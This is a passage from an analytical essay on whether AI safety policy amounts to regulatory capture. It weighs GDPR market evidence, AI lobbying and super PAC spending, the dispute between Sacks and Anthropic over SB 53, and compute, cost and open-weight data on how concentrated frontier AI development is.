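Overall, vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018, about seven months later. But *Privacy and Market Concentration* also reports that the effect persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators examined most closely.

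In a 2020 presentation, Johnson and colleagues gave two reasons why a privacy law might favour large vendors. These vendors have more resources for compliance, and customers may prefer them because their products are better. Both reasons apply to AI. A bank that is accountable for the AI it uses might choose a famous lab with an audited safety plan over an unknown start-up without one, even if the law exempts the start-up.

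The GDPR is a poor guide to laws like SB 53 for other reasons too. It covers small companies as well as large ones, whereas the American state laws exempt smaller developers from their heavier requirements. Websites can also remove a vendor's code in an afternoon, so they can respond to a rule within days. AI developers take months or years to enter the market, so a rule's effect on them could be slower to appear and to fade.

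The GDPR results are therefore better evidence about broad duties than about rules that exempt small developers. A licensing system with a low threshold, or the EU's AI duties, which have no revenue test, would be more comparable to the GDPR. But Johnson and colleagues measured market share, while safety policy might affect who can train the strongest models. Their study supports only the claim that a rule can benefit large companies. They didn't examine whether Google or Facebook caused the law, or whether the gain in privacy was worth a temporary loss of competition.

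### Lobbying money

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from work related to AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta still spent the most among the large technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, with $5.9 million going to lobbying of all kinds.

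OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026. The head of an AI safety group told POGO that "all of the money" favoured no regulation.

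Anthropic is an obvious exception. It spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI, and its lobbyists worked on AI safety standards, cybersecurity and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Export controls fit Stigler's theory better than safety standards such as a duty to publish a safety plan, because they directly keep advanced chips from Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But the controls also have a serious national-security purpose, so their benefit to Anthropic can't settle whether they serve the public.

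### Election money

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections, fought over AI in 2026. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife were also among the largest donors.

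Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. An associated nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised over $80 million by the end of June. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million of this came from Anthropic. The company gave another $20 million in July.

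Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) treated the first donation as election money. Anthropic (2026) says that both donations were only for public education and policy work, and that the nonprofit can't use them to influence any election. This restriction may not change much, because if a group already planned to spend $20 million on education, a restricted gift of that size frees its own money for something else.

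The networks fought hardest over the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is not clear evidence that voters sided with the opponents of regulation.

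By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on that race, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Over the whole election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) also counted cryptocurrency groups and similarly found that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

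The money may have had an effect even where the groups lost elections. Sledge explains that these groups copied a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who opposed its preferred rules. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that the AI groups likewise aim to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to write a bill. This would be regulatory capture by preventing a rule, and it would leave almost no record.

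The spending on both sides is good evidence of what companies and investors want. It provides much less evidence about what they got.

### Sacks's accusation in October 2025

On 14 October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, on being both hopeful about AI and afraid of it. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

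Clark called the attack perplexing. A week later Amodei replied that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He said harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He also said the company would have preferred a national standard to a patchwork of state laws.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 burdens start-ups. The point about customers is weaker, because start-ups that build products on Claude bring Anthropic revenue, but a start-up that trains its own frontier model takes revenue away. In 2026, Anthropic limited how much its best public model would help people develop rival frontier systems.

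Sacks was wrong about who started the push for state AI laws. Scott Wiener, the California senator behind SB 53, had introduced the tougher SB 1047 in early 2024, and Anthropic gave that bill only guarded approval. Anthropic did support later bills, but the campaign was more than a year old by then, so the company wasn't principally responsible for it.

### The donor argument of September 2026

After Amodei proposed slowing frontier AI development, Sacks wrote that METR, the evaluator Amodei had suggested, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Erickson broadened this argument in his column of 19 September, claiming that the people who own Anthropic also fund the movement demanding its regulation, so the company would get rules that suit it and inspectors who are its friends.

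Some of the ties he describes are real. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic in 2021, and both have funded a great deal of work on AI risk. A donor with shares in a lab has a financial interest in rules that favour that lab, and groups that take the donor's money should say so when they recommend such rules.

But several of Erickson's details are wrong or don't support his conclusion:

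| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz led Anthropic's first major funding round | Tallinn led it, and Moskovitz took part |
| Senator Sanders introduced his bill within days of an Anthropic researcher's widely read resignation on 8 September | Sanders had announced the bill on 3 September, so the resignation didn't inspire it |
| 76% of a sample of 3,500 accounts that shared the resignation post were foreign | The figure means little without the share for other posts that spread worldwide |
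| Moskovitz has spent over $1 billion on AI safety advocacy | Erickson doesn't separate advocacy from technical research, which Moskovitz's money also supports |
| Under an approval process based on model size, Anthropic clears the threshold and start-ups don't | A start-up below the threshold wouldn't need approval, though one above it would bear the cost |
| Open models are roughly four months behind closed models and will catch up unless the government prevents it | AISI found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, but a steady lag means that open models keep following without catching up |

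Erickson also writes that the first three accounts to promote the resignation post belonged to people whose groups receive money from a fund that directs Tallinn's giving. Even if that is accurate, people who work on AI risk would be among the first to share such a post anyway. To show a plan, Erickson would need evidence that a donor or the company asked them to share it.

The order of events counts against the idea that donors built a movement to enrich Anthropic. Tallinn funded research on AI risk years before the company existed, and Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI four years before Anthropic's first funding round. The simplest explanation is that worry about AI risk led these donors both to give to safety groups and to invest in a lab that promised to be careful. However they began, these ties create a conflict of interest now that the shares are so valuable.

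The owners also have more varied interests than Erickson suggests, since they include Google, which runs a competing lab. METR depends on donations, so a full list of its donors and their shareholdings would help settle Sacks's claim about investors.

### Testing SB 53

SB 53 is a fair rule on which to try Carpenter and Moss's standard, because it was the main law behind Sacks's accusation and Anthropic openly supported it. The evidence for each claim is uneven:

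| Claim | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic supported SB 53 | It endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, days before the legislature passed it | Nothing |
| The law benefits Anthropic over its rivals | Anthropic already published a safety framework, but so did OpenAI and Google, and smaller developers escape the heavier duties | Each company's compliance costs, and whether customers favour developers that the law covers |
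| Anthropic caused the law | Amodei says the company helped pass it, but Wiener had begun legislating much earlier | Drafts, meeting records, and accounts from legislators of what changed their votes |
| The public is worse off | Eleven months have brought no clear sign of it | An agreed standard for comparison, and data on incidents, prices and new competitors |

The missing standard is the hardest problem. One candidate is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047. They took public comments on a draft, including some that warned against overregulation. The final report favoured transparency, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and independent checks on developers. SB 53 contains the first three. An earlier version also required independent audits, but Wiener removed that section in September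 2025, shortly before Anthropic endorsed the bill.

Judged by the experts' advice, the law therefore moved away from the public interest by becoming weaker. Technology companies had opposed compulsory audits in other bills, so this change fits capture that weakens rules better than Sacks's theory of a company building barriers against start-ups. But it doesn't prove capture, because Wiener may have dropped the audits to win votes or to avoid another veto. Someone would need to find out who asked him to drop them and why.

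Researchers could also test whether the law benefits large developers, using the approach that Johnson and colleagues applied to privacy. They would compare investment, new models and customers at companies just above and just below the $500 million threshold, before and after January 2026. But there are so few frontier developers that one successful product could obscure any effect of the law.

Evidence of intent would probably have to come from inside Anthropic. Musk's lawsuit made public messages between OpenAI's founders about power and control, and similar messages about SB 53 could reveal what Anthropic's executives hoped the law would do. An email welcoming the trouble it would cause competitors, or a draft in which Anthropic had asked for a lower revenue threshold, would strengthen Sacks's case considerably. Sacks produced neither when he made the accusation.

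## How concentrated AI would be without these strategies

The cost of training frontier models and the shortage of chips probably explain most of the concentration in AI, and both would exist without any concern about safety. Because the industry was largely going to end up with the same few companies anyway, even a rule that those companies shaped in their own favor would do little harm to competition.

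### Capability, computing power and revenue

In October 2026, three companies were close together at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 points and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so Google was two to three months behind. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took the top two places in November.

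The Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a separate measure, gives a similar picture. On 3 December Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, while the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Most AI chips belong to large technology companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of how much each leading developer used in December 2025, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last column assumes a world total of 16 million:

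| Developer | Computing power used | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% |

Together these five used about 38% of the world total, which is uncertain because nobody knows how many of the chips sold were already running. If the total were 12 million, the low estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), their share would be 51%.

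That share could grow quickly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power, and their share grows by about a third each year. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

Market share is harder to measure. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives figures for the end of 2023, when OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, including sales through Microsoft, and Google had 7%. Those shares are badly out of date. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and had passed $65 billion by August, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), which adds that competition for customers now extends beyond the "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly".

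Cloutier and colleagues cite Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers. It was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. The comparison overstates Fireworks' usage relative to OpenAI's, because the dates differ and OpenAI's figure leaves out ChatGPT. Tokens from open models are also cheap, so a large share of usage can bring in a small share of revenue.

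### Why so few companies reach the frontier

Developing a model has a large one-time cost, while serving each extra customer costs little. A developer that spends $3 billion on a model has to recover $300 from each customer if it has 10 million customers, but only $30 if it has 100 million. The same model can edit text, check computer code and plan holidays, so a large developer can also spread the cost over many industries.

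The cost has been rising fast. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023 and that spending on computing for frontier models roughly triples every year. At that rate, a comparable model would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026, which fits Konwinski's estimate of billions. If the cost only doubled each year, it would be about $1 billion.

Rising training costs reduce the number of competitors only if revenue fails to keep up. If customers pay AI companies $30 billion a year beyond the cost of running the models, and each frontier lab needs $3 billion a year for training, the market can support ten labs. If training costs then triple every year while that income only doubles, the market can support only about three labs after three years. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear which would grow faster. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold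 in 2025, much faster than training costs have been growing, so demand may support several frontier labs for a while.

A rich newcomer can still join the leading developers. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the world's three highest-rated models. Staying among the leaders is harder. By the end of 2025 xAI had the least computing power of the five developers in the table, and in 2026 it agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic, which will pay up to $15 billion a year for that centre and part of another.

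Chips are scarce partly because one company dominates their supply. In February 2024, a bank estimated Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 98%. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which hurts labs with little revenue the most.

AI researchers tend to join the companies with the most chips, because they want to run large experiments and work alongside other good researchers. A newcomer therefore has to pay extra to hire them away from the leaders. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, which leaves fewer people at universities to teach the next generation.

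Early entrants also had better access to data. Korinek and Vipra cite a study in which 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's web crawlers. A new lab therefore can't freely collect everything that older labs did. Google and Meta can train on data from their own platforms. Data from a chatbot's users gives the leaders a smaller advantage, because it isn't the main source of improvement. It can help a lab that is behind more than one that is ahead if each extra batch of data adds much less than the one before.

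Some concentration came from ordinary business deals rather than safety rules. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon and Google made similar deals with the start-ups Adept and Character.ai. In October 2024 OpenAI insisted that new investors not back its rivals.

The most worrying cause is the use of AI to speed up AI research. A lab with better internal models can build the next generation faster, which could increase its lead until nobody can catch up. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase by May 2026, according to a summary of the company's data by the newsletter writer heeki.

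So far, the public rankings show no runaway leader. Google dropped back after February 2026, then came within three points of the top in October. The feedback helps a lab pull ahead only if its tools are better than its rivals', and the leading labs' tools have been fairly similar. But a lab could gain a large private lead before releasing anything, so the rankings might not show a runaway until it was well under way.

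### What spreads capability

AI of a given capability quickly gets cheaper to use. OpenAI cut the cost of generating text by 92% within 20 months of releasing GPT-4. In April 2026, Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for Claude Mythos Preview. By November, it charged $8 for the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

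Making AI models cheaper to reproduce doesn't necessarily increase the number of frontier developers. If the cost of reproducing a particular model halves every year, a follower can match today's $3 billion model for $750 million in two years. But if frontier costs keep tripling every year, the leader will be spending $27 billion by then. Only two or three companies might be able to afford that, even if many could match today's best model.

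Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets followers skip some of the leader's work. In Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI discuss whether distillation explains the gap between Chinese and American models. A developer that relies on copying will always be somewhat behind, because it needs a stronger model to copy. Distillation would therefore produce a steady lag, but so would having capable researchers with fewer chips. If followers do depend on copying, American labs could widen the gap by keeping their best models private, and restricting access would concentrate capability more than it has so far.

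Open-weight releases spread capability furthest, but estimates of how far these models lag behind the closed frontier vary:

| Measure | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average | January 2026 to about June | 4 months |
| Epoch's index for cybersecurity, best open-weight model | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, best open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
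| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, best American open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

The first two figures come from separate analyses by Epoch AI and the last two from Raschka. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Part of the variation comes from the method. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an open model's score usually falls between those of two earlier frontier models, so the measured lag depends on which one the analyst counts from. It also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. These differences make it hard to say whether open models are catching up.

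Open weights don't remove the advantage of large companies either. Amazon made the best American open-weight model, Ergo, and Moonshot's investors include the Chinese technology giants Alibaba and Tencent. People who want to run a very large open model usually have to rent chips, and five companies own most of them. This partly supports Amodei's claim that open weights shift power to whoever has the chips. But customers can move an open model to another cloud company, whereas only the developer decides who can use a closed one.

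### DeepSeek and the few-actor premise

DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025, is the best-known challenge to the idea that only a few developers matter. By Raschka's measure, it was 130 days behind the frontier. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been 71 days behind when it was released six months earlier.

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, then a new type of model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with restricted access to chips, matched them 130 days later with R1, which it released for free. This was impressive, but it did not put DeepSeek in the lead.

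Cloutier and colleagues write, surely with some exaggeration, that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they think later Chinese models are different. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. In April 2026 the best open-weight models were within three points of Google's and Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and six points behind OpenAI's, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). They are also much cheaper to use, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports.

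American developers have made every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Whether this supports a strategy that relies on a few developers depends on what the strategy requires. An adviser who wants to reach whoever first builds a dangerous new capability has been right to talk to a handful of American companies. But a government that wants to keep the capability within those companies has perhaps three to seven months before someone else can publish it. The funder's advisers could therefore help a lab discover a danger and warn others about it, but by the following year their advice to three labs would no longer reach everyone who had the capability.

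### How much safety policy could have added

Even a licensing system would add little to the cost of entry compared with the growth in training costs. In the earlier example, a challenger with a $2 billion budget would pay about 3% of it for a licence. If training costs triple every year, they rise by 3% about every ten days. A long wait for approval could harm a challenger more than the cost of the licence, especially if it has nothing else to sell.

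Export controls on chips are the policy most likely to have changed who owns computing power. A generous guess is that without the controls, Chinese buyers would hold an extra tenth of the world's AI chips, taken proportionally from all other owners. The five American companies' share would then fall from 71% to about 64%. That drop is roughly as large as the rise in their share since early 2024, but they would still own nearly two-thirds. The controls also have military aims, so safety arguments aren't solely responsible for their effects.

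Funding safety-minded labs probably made AI capability less concentrated, since two of today's three leading developers began as such labs. Without any strategies that rely on a few developers, the frontier could therefore have been more concentrated than it is now.

These comparisons suggest that safety strategy accounts for a small part of today's concentration in capability and computing power, and that on balance it could even reduce concentration in capability. Its effect on market share is less certain, because customers may prefer labs with a reputation for safety. The comparisons don't apply to political power. Safety strategy may account for much more of the concentration there, because safety policy creates many of the committees, audits and agreements through which labs gain official standing.

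### Before and after the rules

Much of the concentration came before the safety laws. OpenAI's models already had 69% of the market at the end of 2023. The EU's duties for powerful models took effect in August 2025 and California's SB 53 in January 2026, so most of the increase in chip ownership from 63% to 71% happened before either.

Over the same period, more labs had been developing highly capable models. In September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, which was by then 20 months old. The small gap that remained among the best models is stronger evidence that capability had spread. In blind comparisons, people would be expected to prefer the top lab's answer to the fourth-ranked lab's only about 58% of the time.

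Comparing figures from before and after a law takes effect can also mislead. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first three months after SB 53, a California reporting law, took effect, because customers wanted its coding tools. Growth that large could easily hide a small effect of the law.

Some strategies that rely on a few actors were already in use in the earlier period. Donors had been backing safety-minded labs for years, and the chip controls dated from 2022. Companies may also prepare for a law before it takes effect, or stay out of a market where they expect one.

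Comparing places has similar problems. According to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. Europe has the strictest law of the three and no leading lab, but Korinek and Vipra had already noted that it lacked one in 2024, before the law's duties for powerful models began. They warned that heavy rules could make it harder for European developers to catch up, so the law might prolong the problem even if it didn't cause it. American states are also hard to compare, because their laws affect labs elsewhere and all the labs compete in one national market.

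These comparisons can't establish cause because too many other things changed at once and there are only a few frontier labs to compare. Sudden changes that affected some companies but not others would give better evidence, and the government's export-control order of June 2026 may provide it. The order took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for about three weeks, and daily records from services that offer many companies' models could show where its customers went. If nearly all of them switched to OpenAI and Google, that would suggest restrictions on one leader mostly help the others. If many moved to smaller developers or open models and stayed there, the order would have made the market less concentrated.

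Researchers could similarly use quarterly records of chip purchases to see how ownership changed each time export controls were tightened or loosened. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes a dataset that already separates Chinese customers from the large American companies. To study licensing and safety laws, researchers would need the reasons investors gave for turning down new labs, which are less public. The critics would have evidence that these laws keep rivals out if investors cited the cost or delay of regulation, but if they mostly cited the price of chips, repealing the safety laws would do little for competition.
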